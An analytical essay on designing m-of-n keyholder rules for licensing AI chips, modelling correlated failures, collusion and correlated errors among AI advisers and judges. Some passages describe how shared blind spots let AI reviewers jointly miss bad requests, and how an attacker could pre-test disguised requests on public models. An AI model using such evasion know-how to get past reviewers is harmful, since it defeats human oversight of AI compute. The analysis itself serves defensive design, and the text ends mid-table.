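Lagos and Ávila put typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share an environment, design or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate the factor with a checklist. In the method that *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies to digital control systems in nuclear plants, they grade a design on eight features, add up the points and divide by 51,000. The resulting beta factor ranges from 0.001 for a design with the best grades on every feature to 0.3 for one with the worst.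 These figures are at most a starting point for licensing, because they describe equipment that fails through wear or mistakes, whereas an attacker would deliberately look for a weakness that several keyholders share.

The beta factor also weakens the case for replacing a few good keyholders with many ordinary ones. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), which concerns groups of computers that must agree on shared data, shows that nine machines that each fail 8% of the time are as dependable as three that each fail 1% of the time. Both groups work 99.97% of the time under majority rule. Frank and colleagues stress that real faults cluster around software updates and newly found vulnerabilities, but this calculation assumes that machines fail independently. With a beta factor of 10% in both groups, the group of nine fails 0.82% of the time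 and the group of three fails 0.12% of the time, because the less reliable machines have a larger common shock and adding more of them doesn't reduce it.

### Shocks that hit one bloc

Most shared causes of failure affect some keyholders but not others. A government can coerce institutions on its own territory, and a flaw in a supplier's product affects its customers. The Marshall–Olkin model allows for this by giving every possible group of keyholders its own shock, a random event that makes the whole group fail at once.

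*The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) describes the general model, in which each non-empty subset of components has a shock with an independent random arrival time, and a component fails when the first shock that includes it arrives. In the Marshall–Olkin case, the arrival times follow exponential distributions, so a shock with a yearly rate λ arrives within T years with probability 1 − e^(−λT). Five keyholders have 31 non-empty subsets, each with its own rate. In practice a designer would set most of these rates to zero and keep the shocks with a recognisable cause. The model has been used similarly in finance, where *Exchangeable exogenous shock models* (2016) cites earlier work on how defaults by European borrowers in different countries depend on one another.

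Now put keyholders A, B and C under one government, which has a 2% chance of coercing all three in a given window. Each of the five also has the usual 5% chance of separate compromise. If the coercion happens, A, B and C form a quorum under 3-of-5. If it doesn't, the independent model applies:

W = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 = 0.0211

The risk rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Only a small part of that increase comes from the higher total risk that A, B and C now carry. Reducing their separate risks to keep each keyholder's total at 5% still gives 2.05%.

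Requiring a fourth signature cuts the risk to 0.20%, because under 4-of-5 the government also needs D or E, and at least one of them is compromised 9.75% of the time. The extra signature is worth requiring if a wrongful licence is more than about four times as bad as a stoppage. A shock that hits everyone raised that break-even ratio to 87. The designer therefore needs to know whether the common cause reaches all the keyholders whose signatures the rule would require, not just that keyholders are correlated.

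Moving C to an institution outside the government's reach would be less disruptive than raising m. It would lower the risk under 3-of-5 to 0.40% and leave stoppages from ordinary absence at 0.86%, whereas 4-of-5 would raise them to 8.1%. It would also end the government's ability to block licences by itself, which 4-of-5 would preserve.

Deciding which keyholders belong in the same bloc takes judgement. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It also warns that uncertainty in its models can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. If a licensing body put all its members in one bloc because they all use the internet, it would learn very little about who should hold the next key.

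*Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) describes a common simplification in which every group of the same size has the same shock rate, so five keyholders need only five rates. Using it here would be a mistake because A, B and C would be no more likely to fail together than A, D and E, although only the first group shares a government.

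### An uncertain failure rate that everyone shares

Even when nobody can identify a specific shock, all the keyholders may be more likely to fail in some windows than in others, for example during an international crisis. The beta-binomial model represents this by drawing one failure rate for the whole group in each window. The keyholders then fail independently at that rate.

The rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, here u and v. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the relations needed to set them, for the case of an AI model that makes repeated attempts at the same problem:

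average rate p = u/(u + v) and ρ = 1/(u + v + 1)

Turning these round gives

u = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and v = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, u is 0.45 and v is 8.55. The chance that exactly k of n keyholders are compromised is then

C(n, k) × B(k + u, n − k + v) / B(u, v)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistical software can compute. For five keyholders, the chances of exactly three, four and five compromises are 0.85%, 0.15% and 0.016%, so the chance of a wrongful licence under 3-of-5 is about 1.0%. At ρ = 0.25 the three figures are 1.6%, 0.66% and 0.19%, and the total is about 2.5%.

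Correlation also makes windows with no compromise more common. Five independent keyholders get through a window without one 77% of the time, compared with 81% at ρ = 0.1 and 85% at ρ = 0.25. The share rises because the average number of compromises stays the same but they fall in fewer windows. A body whose keyholders' failures are strongly correlated can therefore have a cleaner record than one with independent keyholders, until several are compromised in the same window.

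Adding keyholders helps far less than in the independent model. At ρ = 0.25, going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 lowers the risk only from 2.5% to 2.0%. With very many keyholders, the compromised fraction is close to the shared rate, so a simple majority rule fails whenever that rate exceeds one half. This happens about 1.3% of the time, and adding more keyholders of the same kind cannot lower the risk below that level.

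If every keyholder must approve, adding keyholders in this model lowers the chance that all of them are compromised towards zero, but slowly. At ρ = 0.25, that chance falls from 0.19% with five keyholders to 0.034% with ten. If keyholders were compromised independently, it would fall from about one in three million to one in ten trillion.

The model can also be read as describing a constant rate whose value the designer is unsure of. The arithmetic for a single window is the same, but the windows are no longer independent. If the keyholders are worse than expected, they will be worse in every window. The body can also learn a constant rate from experience, which it can't do if the rate changes unpredictably.

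### Why the same correlation can mean different risks

The beta-binomial and all-keyholder shock models can have the same failure probability for each keyholder and the same correlation between every pair, yet give different probabilities that three or more keyholders fail together. Both correlated columns here use a failure probability of p = 5% and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.1.

| Rule | Independent | One shock for all | Shared uncertain rate |
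|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.61% | 1.0% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.53% | 0.17% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 0.52% | 0.016% |

The shared rate is more dangerous than the single shock under 3-of-5, but under 5-of-5 the single shock is over 30 times worse. Data on pairs of keyholders can't settle which model is right, because both models make the same predictions about pairs.

Lagos and Ávila show how much the results of such models can differ in large systems. They set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise beta factor and calculated how many of 30 components would fail, on average, at the first failure. The average ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 at a beta factor of 5%, from 1.24 to 6.0 at 20%, and from 1.94 to 15 at 50%. A licensing body will have fewer than 30 keyholders, so the spread will be narrower, but the table shows that it matters even with five.

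### The effective number of keyholders

It would be convenient to convert a group of entangled keyholders into an equivalent number of separate ones. Statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

It comes from the variance of an average, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows for correlated votes. Give each keyholder a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise. Each of these outcomes has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The average of all n outcomes therefore has variance

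p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of k independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number.

For nine keyholders at ρ = 0.25, the effective number is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand keyholders would count as fewer than four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to the errors of nine AI judges.

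This is a good warning against trusting the nominal count, but a poor basis for choosing m, because a threshold isn't an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026), a theoretical study of how large groups correct their environment, draws the same distinction: adding independent inputs makes an average more precise without moving it, but makes a small bias more decisive in a majority vote. The variance of an average also depends only on pairs of keyholders, whereas a wrongful licence under 5-of-9 depends on five of them failing in the same window. Pairwise correlations don't determine how likely that is.

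Suppose a designer takes the figure literally and treats nine keyholders at ρ = 0.25 as three independent ones.

| Rule | Three independent keyholders | Nine with a shared uncertain rate | Nine with one shock for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.73% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Unanimity | 0.013% | 0.045% | 1.3% |

The shortcut understates every one of these risks, and for unanimity under a common shock it is wrong by a factor of about 100.

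The effective number can also overstate the risk that all advisers are wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of advisers who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors share a hidden common influence. With 14 independent advisers, all would be wrong together on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variables, this happened on about one in 2,000, or 10,000 times as often. That setting produces a correlation of about 0.12 between the errors themselves, which makes the effective number 5.5. Treating the group as 5.5 independent advisers predicts that all would be wrong on about one question in 750, nearly three times the simulated rate.

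### Listing who might fail together

Another approach from computer science needs no probabilities. The designer lists the sets of participants that might fail together, then looks for a rule that still works if any one of those sets fails. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) calls these *fail-prone sets*. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) explains that they are the same as the largest sets in a *general adversary structure*. Malkhi and Reiter developed the idea while working on replicated data, and Hirt and Maurer developed it independently.

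A *Byzantine quorum system* is a set of quorums that copes with such a list even when the failed participants lie. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) states its two conditions:

- Consistency: any two quorums share at least one participant who has not failed.
- Availability: for every fail-prone set, some quorum contains nobody from that set.

Such a system exists only if no three fail-prone sets together include every participant. If the fail-prone sets are all the groups of f participants, this becomes the familiar requirement that n > 3f.

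Licences usually need a weaker condition than databases do. To stop a database from accepting two conflicting entries, no three fail-prone sets (groups of keyholders that might fail together) may include everybody between them. Two legitimate licences for different chips don't conflict, so it is enough for every quorum to include one keyholder who would refuse a forbidden licence. This requires only that no two fail-prone sets include everybody. Suppose two such sets, F and G, did. Some quorum must avoid F, in case F is absent, and all of that quorum's members would be in G, so G could issue a wrongful licence alone. If no two sets include everybody, the designer can make a quorum out of everyone outside each fail-prone set. The absence of one set then can't block a licence, and no set can issue one alone. If any f of the n keyholders might fail, this means n must exceed 2f. The stronger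 condition returns if licences must respect a shared total, such as a cap on computing power, because two quorums with no honest member in common could each approve an amount that only one of them should.

A rule that lists which sets of keyholders can approve a licence can be better than one that only counts signers. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) gives an example in which a quorum system that accounts for correlations tolerates more failures than any threshold could. The five keyholders from the Marshall–Olkin example show the same effect if the 3-of-5 rule also requires D or E to be among the signers.

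| Rule, with A, B and C under one government | Chance of a wrongful licence | Chance of a stoppage from absence |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 2.1% | 0.86% |
| 3-of-5 including D or E | 0.30% | 1.6% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.20% | 8.1% |

The proviso removes most of the risk and causes only a fraction of the stoppages that a fourth signature would. However, it lets D and E block every licence if they act together, so it suits a body that trusts those two not to withhold approval to extract favours.

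A chip that counts separate signatures can check such a proviso easily, because each signature identifies its keyholder. Brandão and colleagues give the similar example of a signature that is valid only if each of three groups has contributed. A joint signature made from shares of one key doesn't show who took part, so the designer would have to build the proviso into how the shares are distributed.

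Long lists are awkward to write and check, but some can be written compactly. *Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025), for example, divides the participants into two groups and sets a separate limit on how many in each may be corrupt. General lists can also slow down the software that keeps keyholders' records in agreement. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) proves that reaching agreement despite the failures on such a list often takes far more communication than doing so under a simple threshold, by a factor that grows with a root of n. This is unlikely to matter for a dozen keyholders.

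### The bloc rule

A plain m-of-n rule can still take account of blocs if the designer chooses m and n with them in mind. Let g be the number of keyholders in the largest bloc. Allow for the whole bloc to turn against the rules, and for t more keyholders outside it to join in. Together they must fall short of a quorum:

g + t < m

Next, let the whole bloc refuse to sign legitimate licences while a more keyholders outside it are missing. The remaining n − g − a must still make a quorum:

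m ≤ n − g − a

If the t traitors might also refuse to sign, a has to include them. Putting the two conditions together gives the *bloc rule*:

g + t < m ≤ n − g − a

A suitable m exists only if n is at least 2g + t + a + 1. At that minimum, m must be g + t + 1.

| Largest bloc (g) | Further traitors (t) | Further absences (a) | Smallest n | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
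| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 6 |

A scheme needs one more keyholder for each additional traitor or absence it must tolerate, but two more for each additional member of the largest bloc. Spreading keys across governments is therefore a more efficient way to gain safety than recruiting more keyholders. When one government has three of five keys, no value of m works, because that government can issue licences alone if m is 3 or less and block them alone if m is 3 or more.

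Governments may also collude. To guard against that, g should be the combined size of the two largest blocs, which must still be less than half of n. This is impossible with three or four equal blocs, so a body meant to withstand any two governments, both as cheats and as hold-outs, needs at least five blocs. A designer who is willing to let one bloc stop the chips, as with an emergency brake, can drop g from the second condition and require only that m be at most n − a.

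In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) also arrive at the first half of the bloc rule by studying groups of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. They define the *cut* as the smallest number of root causes that can affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If one stale data feed affects three reviewers under a 3-of-5 rule, the cut is 1, although five reviewers vote.

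He and Yu prove that an m-of-n rule has a cut of at least k exactly when no k − 1 causes together reach m reviewers. For k = 2, no single cause may reach m reviewers, which is the condition g < m. They also prove that adding reviewers while leaving m unchanged never increases the cut. A licensing body that goes from 3-of-5 to 3-of-9 for "more oversight" would gain availability but give the attacker more keyholders to choose from.

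Their evidence consists of proofs and of simulations in which they programmed the faults themselves, so it confirms the logic but does not show how often shared causes occur. The cut also gives a cause that occurs once a century the same weight as one that occurs every month. It can overstate the danger, too, because a reviewer who sees bad data may still reject the action.

### What each approach asks the designer to know

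| Approach | What the designer must supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | The chance of failure and the share due to a common shock | Causes that reach only some keyholders |
| Marshall–Olkin | A chance for each shock, up to 31 for five keyholders and 511 for nine | Any shock the designer didn't think of |
| Beta-binomial | The average chance of failure and ρ | Which keyholders are linked |
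| Effective number | n and ρ | How likely large groups are to fail together |
| Fail-prone sets | Every set that might fail together | How likely each set is to fail |
| Bloc rule | The largest bloc, and limits on further traitors and absences | Likelihood, and any overlap between blocs |

The probability models depend on the numbers that are hardest to get. In nuclear engineering, where people have collected failure data for decades, *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that analysts generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how much of it is due to common causes. A licensing body would start with less data. At p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, a given pair of keyholders would both be compromised about once in 138 renewal windows, compared with once in 400 if they were independent. With weekly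 licences, telling these rates apart would take many years of serious security failures, and nobody would let the body keep operating for that long.

Some recent designs for AI committees nevertheless rely on such measurements. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) selects its reviewers partly by the measured correlation between each pair's errors. It argues that a simple majority isn't enough when reviewers share a model family. These data are obtainable because AI reviewers can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, but keyholders' responses to bribes and threats can't be tested that way. Pairwise figures would also miss larger groups that fail together, which determine whether a quorum fails. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) is more cautious. It treats differences in identity or provider as hypotheses, needing separate evidence, about how many reviewers might back the same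 mistake.

A licensing body can identify fail-prone sets by finding out who employs each keyholder, which courts can give them orders, who supplies their hardware and who administers their software. Experiments on whether people and software fail independently can then suggest which of those links matter most. The bloc rule narrows the choice of m and n without any estimate of ρ, and the Marshall–Olkin model can estimate the risk from the few shocks large enough to name. It makes sense to use them in that order, because a wrong probability shifts the expected loss somewhat, while overlooking a bloc can let one person obtain approvals that were meant to require three conspirators.

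He and Yu prove that finding another shared cause can never raise the cut, so an incomplete list of shared causes can overstate the cut but not understate it. The t and a in the bloc rule are therefore partly an allowance for shared causes that nobody has found yet, and setting both to zero assumes that the list is complete.

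## Experiments on whether people and software fail independently

Keyholders who share no employer, government or supplier can still fail together. They may misjudge the same difficult request, or talk one another into taking a bribe. Researchers have tested whether computer programs, operating systems, students and AI models fail independently, and have usually found that they do not.

### Programs written separately

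In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having several people write the same program without consulting one another, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. With three versions, this method, called *N-version programming*, resembles a 2-of-3 rule because two sound programs outvote a faulty one. Predictions of how well it would work often assumed that the versions failed independently.

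The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

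The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would give about 126 such inputs if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Voting still helped: three versions deciding by majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs, nearly 20 times better than a single version. If their failures had been independent, they would have been over 600 times better. An average correlation of only about 0.02 produced this gap. Three such versions would count as 2.9 independent ones under the effective-number formula, but a majority of them failed about 34 times as often as it would have if failures were independent. When individual failures are rare, even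 a correlation this small can account for almost all the joint failures.

The students had apparently made the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of them. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same parts.

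Keyholders who review a licence request separately could likewise all miss the same problem. Their situation is worse in one respect, because Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, while somebody who wants a forbidden licence will look for the request that reviewers find hardest to judge.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. They said it had used a casual process with classroom programmers, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much variety. In the critics' own later study, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair of faults was identical.

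In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This had happened in their own experiment, sometimes through faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They also argued that the UCLA specification, which was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, left the programmers less room to differ. Where the UCLA group had published failure rates, its programs were much less reliable than those in the 1986 experiment.

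A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, was a second test. By Knight and Leveson's account, it used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and the programs again did not fail independently. A single program failed 0.6% of the time and a majority of three failed 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement but about half the improvement that independence would give.

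Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence because, unlike their critics, they measured it. A more disciplined process might still reduce joint failures, but the critics offered no data on that. Neither experiment showed that extra versions are useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed they were. Separate reviewers probably help, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

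Testing can't easily restore confidence in a failure rate calculated by multiplying individual rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. A licensing body would face the same difficulty. For a 5-of-9 rule with weekly renewals, the model that assumes independence predicts about one wrongful licence in 600 years, so decades without one would be only weak evidence for the model.

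### Flaws shared by operating systems

Keyholders are unlikely to commission 27 versions of their signing software, but they can run it on different operating systems. To examine how much protection that gives, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, counted the security flaws shared by each pair among 11 server operating systems. They used 2,270 flaws recorded for these systems in a US government database between 1994 and 2011.

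The number of shared flaws depended heavily on the pair of operating systems. Windows Server 2003 and 2008 shared 282, or 84% of those recorded for the newer system. Debian and Red Hat, two versions of Linux, shared 66. NetBSD and Ubuntu, which come from different families, shared none.

Removing unneeded software also reduced the number of shared flaws. Garcia and colleagues considered servers that had no bundled applications and that an attacker could reach only over a network, much as a careful keyholder would set up a signing machine. On these servers, the two Windows systems shared 40 flaws, Debian and Red Hat shared 13, and 18 of the 55 possible pairs shared none.

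Flaws common to many systems were rare. On these stripped-down servers, 130 flaws affected exactly two systems and 43 affected three, but only seven affected four or more. The most widespread flaw was in the code that handles internet connections and affected six systems, three from the BSD family and three from Windows. It let an attacker disable a machine but not take it over. A flaw like that could stop keyholders from signing even if they had chosen different systems, but it wouldn't let an attacker sign for them.

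We can't get a value for p or ρ from this study, because Garcia and colleagues counted published flaws rather than attacks. They assume that one attack works on every system with the same flaw, which may overstate the danger, but their count leaves out unreported flaws, which understates it. The systems they studied are also long out of date. Shared ancestry probably still matters more than the name on the product. If A uses one version of Windows and B uses the next, a designer should put them in the same bloc for software attacks.

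### Pairs who lie together

Unlike programs, people can make deals with each other. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether people are more dishonest together than alone by asking pairs of students in Germany to roll dice. Player A rolled in private and typed in a number. Player B saw that number, rolled in private and typed in another. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise both earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the dice.

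Honest players would report a match in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported one in 81.5%. Students who rolled both dice themselves reported matches 55% of the time. Many people therefore lied when acting alone, but pairs lied more.

The players also influenced each other. Five of the 20 A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 B players did so. The correlation between the two players' most blatant lying was 0.58. In a British repetition with 40 pairs, seven A players reported a six every time, and five of their partners always reported a match, compared with seven of the other 33 B players. That correlation was 0.42. Both values are well above the 0.1 and 0.25 used to illustrate the models of joint failure, though the margins of error are wide because the samples are so small.

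Weisel and Shalvi suggest that B treats A's run of sixes as an invitation to lie. Keyholders who sign in sequence could send a similar signal, since each one who signs a dubious licence shows the next that someone has already gone along with it. Expectations may matter even without a signal. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) cites research suggesting that people act corruptly when they assume that those around them will.

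When B earned a flat euro per round, reported matches fell from 81.5% to about 41%, even though A still profited from each match. Giving A the flat fee instead had a similar effect. A licensing body should therefore avoid paying keyholders per licence or letting them share in the profits of the chips they approve. Flat pay didn't eliminate the lying, though, because some B players lied purely to benefit their partner.

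### Bribery with a second approver

Many organisations require two people to approve important decisions. Anti-corruption advisers often recommend this rule, known as the *four-eyes principle*, but Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses it as an example of a measure that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send up to 12 units of money to an official, who received three times as much. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units and cost other participants or a charity 24. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

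In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they did not agree after that, the honest choice prevailed. A corrupt favour therefore required both officials to approve it, just as a wrongful licence requires both keyholders to approve it under a 2-of-2 rule.

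With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. With two officials who each received the full tripled bribe, 47% did. When the two had to split the bribe, 42% did, partly because the bribers offered more. If each official had independently agreed 25% of the time, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

Correlation alone can't explain this result, because two officials who each have a 25% chance of being corrupt and always act alike would still produce corrupt deals only 25% of the time. To reach 47%, each official must have become more willing to take part when there was a second official. Schickora attributes this to pairs being better at working out that cooperating with the briber would be profitable over several rounds. Pairs were much more likely than single officials to accept large bribes, and slightly less likely to accept small ones.

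Two other experiments had mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015) studied 504 students in Germany and China. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries, whether paying or receiving bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) added a second person on the briber's side only. This made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly.

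*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a student paper by Horten, proposes communication as an explanation for the conflicting results. This is plausible but needs a direct test, because Schickora did not test two officials deciding without any contact. The answer matters for licensing because keyholders who can't talk also can't warn each other about a suspicious request. As a compromise, each keyholder could record a decision and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's.

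### From students to officials

Most of the people in these studies were students. In a June 2026 mailing-list discussion, Jones (*N-version programming moves the goal posts*) compared this with the long-running complaint that psychology relies too heavily on American undergraduates. For the bribery and dice games, the bigger problem is that the students had little at stake. Schickora's participants earned an average of €14.37. Weisel and Shalvi found that doubling the payments from £6 to £12 didn't change how often people lied, but that is weak evidence of what an official would do for several million.

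The penalties were unrealistic too. Nobody in the dice game could get caught, and Schickora replaced the risk of detection with a fixed fee and used neutral wording that never mentioned corruption. An official who guards a national asset has passed a background check and could lose a career or go to prison for taking a bribe. Both should make corruption rarer than in a laboratory. But a foreign intelligence service can offer far more than a student with 12 units to spend, and it can take years to build trust and threaten an official's family.

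These differences rule out copying a 47% corruption rate or a correlation of 0.58 into a model of chip licensing. None of the games included coercion or hacking, and none tested a rule like 3-of-5, under which honest keyholders outside the quorum might notice the wrongdoing and report it. The games are still useful for showing that a second approver can make the first more corrupt. A designer therefore needs a reason to assume that each keyholder's p stays the same as the body grows.

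### Keyholders who rely on one another

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan raised the same concern about guards, arguing that adding security forces at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may also check less carefully because they expect their colleagues to catch whatever they miss, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel safer with extra guards may take risks that cancel out the benefit. Sagan used organisation theory and past accidents to explain how redundancy can backfire, but didn't measure how often it does.

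An m-of-n rule partly answers the point about insiders, but shirking is harder to prevent. One of nine keyholders may read a request less closely than one of three would, expecting the others to check it, and all nine may reason this way.

The binomial model can include this effect by letting p and q depend on n. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the n keyholders has an n% chance of being compromised and a 2n% chance of being absent, which gives the usual 5% and 10% when there are five keyholders. Keyholders otherwise fail independently.

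| Rule | Wrongful licence, p fixed at 5% | Wrongful licence, p rising with n | Stoppage, q rising with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.071% | 0.94% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.055% | 1.2% |
| 6-of-11 | 0.0006% | 0.050% | 1.9% |
| 7-of-13 | 0.0001% | 0.052% | 3.0% |

With p rising, adding keyholders beyond seven gives little further protection against wrongful licences, and the risk of wrongful licences increases beyond 11. Stoppages are least likely with five keyholders. A body would then have a reason to stop adding keyholders even if more good candidates were available at no cost.

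Mild shirking reduces the benefit of a larger body but does not make it worse than a smaller one. A 4-of-7 rule protects better against wrongful licences than 3-of-5 unless the two extra members raise everyone's chance of compromise from 5% to about 8%. A 5-of-9 rule protects better than 3-of-5 unless the extra members raise that chance to about 10.6%.

In Schickora's game, adding a second official made corruption more likely. Two independent officials are safer than one with a 25% rate only if each is corrupt less than 50% of the time, because 50% of 50% is 25%. Two independent officials would produce the joint rate of 47% if each were corrupt 69% of the time. Nobody has measured how much keyholders' individual rates rise with n, so a designer can't read the best n from the table. But if a sixth or seventh member would mostly sign whatever the others had signed, the body is probably better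 off without that person.

### AI advisers with the same blind spots

Keyholders with many requests to review may ask an AI system to check the requests first. Using different systems protects keyholders from a shared error only if those systems make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 350 models err independently. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed.

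*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models used as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures are out of date, but the trend gives no reason to expect today's models to be more independent.

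A licensing decision, unlike a multiple-choice question, has only two answers, so two advisers who are both wrong always agree. The important measure is how often several advisers are wrong about the same request. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. If nine AI judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, the effective-number formula implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

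Suppose five keyholders each follow a different AI adviser, each adviser wrongly clears 5% of forbidden requests, and the correlation is 0.44. Under the beta-binomial model, a 3-of-5 rule would approve about 3.8% of forbidden requests, which is only slightly better than the 5% for one adviser alone. If the advisers were independent, the rule would approve 0.12%. Judging answers to test questions differs from reviewing licences, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An attacker could raise it by testing a disguised request on publicly available models before submitting it.

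The signing software may have the same weakness. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have returned to N-version programming now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. Five keyholders could each have their own program, but if one model wrote all five, the same mistakes could appear in every version. Even programs from different models would need a test like Knight and Leveson's before anyone treated them as independent.

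A body that expects its keyholders to use AI could require every quorum to include someone who reviews the request without AI, much as the modified 3-of-5 rule required a signature from D or E. That person would need the skill to spot what the models miss and enough time to read the request properly.

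## Records of absence, loss, coercion and insider misconduct

The tables so far use invented rates, such as a 5% chance that someone compromises a given keyholder in a renewal window and a 10% chance that a keyholder is absent. Institutions that already guard keys should be able to supply better rates. The volunteers who guard the internet's root key are the closest match to a licensing body, because they also meet on a schedule to approve signatures that expire.

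### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check that an answer is genuine. Each signature relies on another higher up, and the chain ends at a single root key. The IANA staff of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, look after this key. About four times a year, they hold a ceremony at which the root key is used to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. If those signatures expired without being replaced, DNSSEC checks would start to fail worldwide.

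IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 places for outside keyholders. Seven "crypto officers" serve a facility in Culpeper, Virginia, seven more serve one in El Segundo, California, and seven people hold shares of a recovery key. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) names the first 21 keyholders, who came from countries including Benin, Nepal, Sweden and Uruguay. Four of them still serve. Forty people have held the 21 places, so 19 have left over about 340 years of combined service, a rate of between 5% and 6% a year.

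IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds. Three of a site's seven officers must take part before the device that holds the root key will work. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of the seven recovery shares. The policy doesn't derive either number, but at the illustrative rates they make sense together:

| Rule | Chance of a wrongful approval | Chance that absence blocks it |
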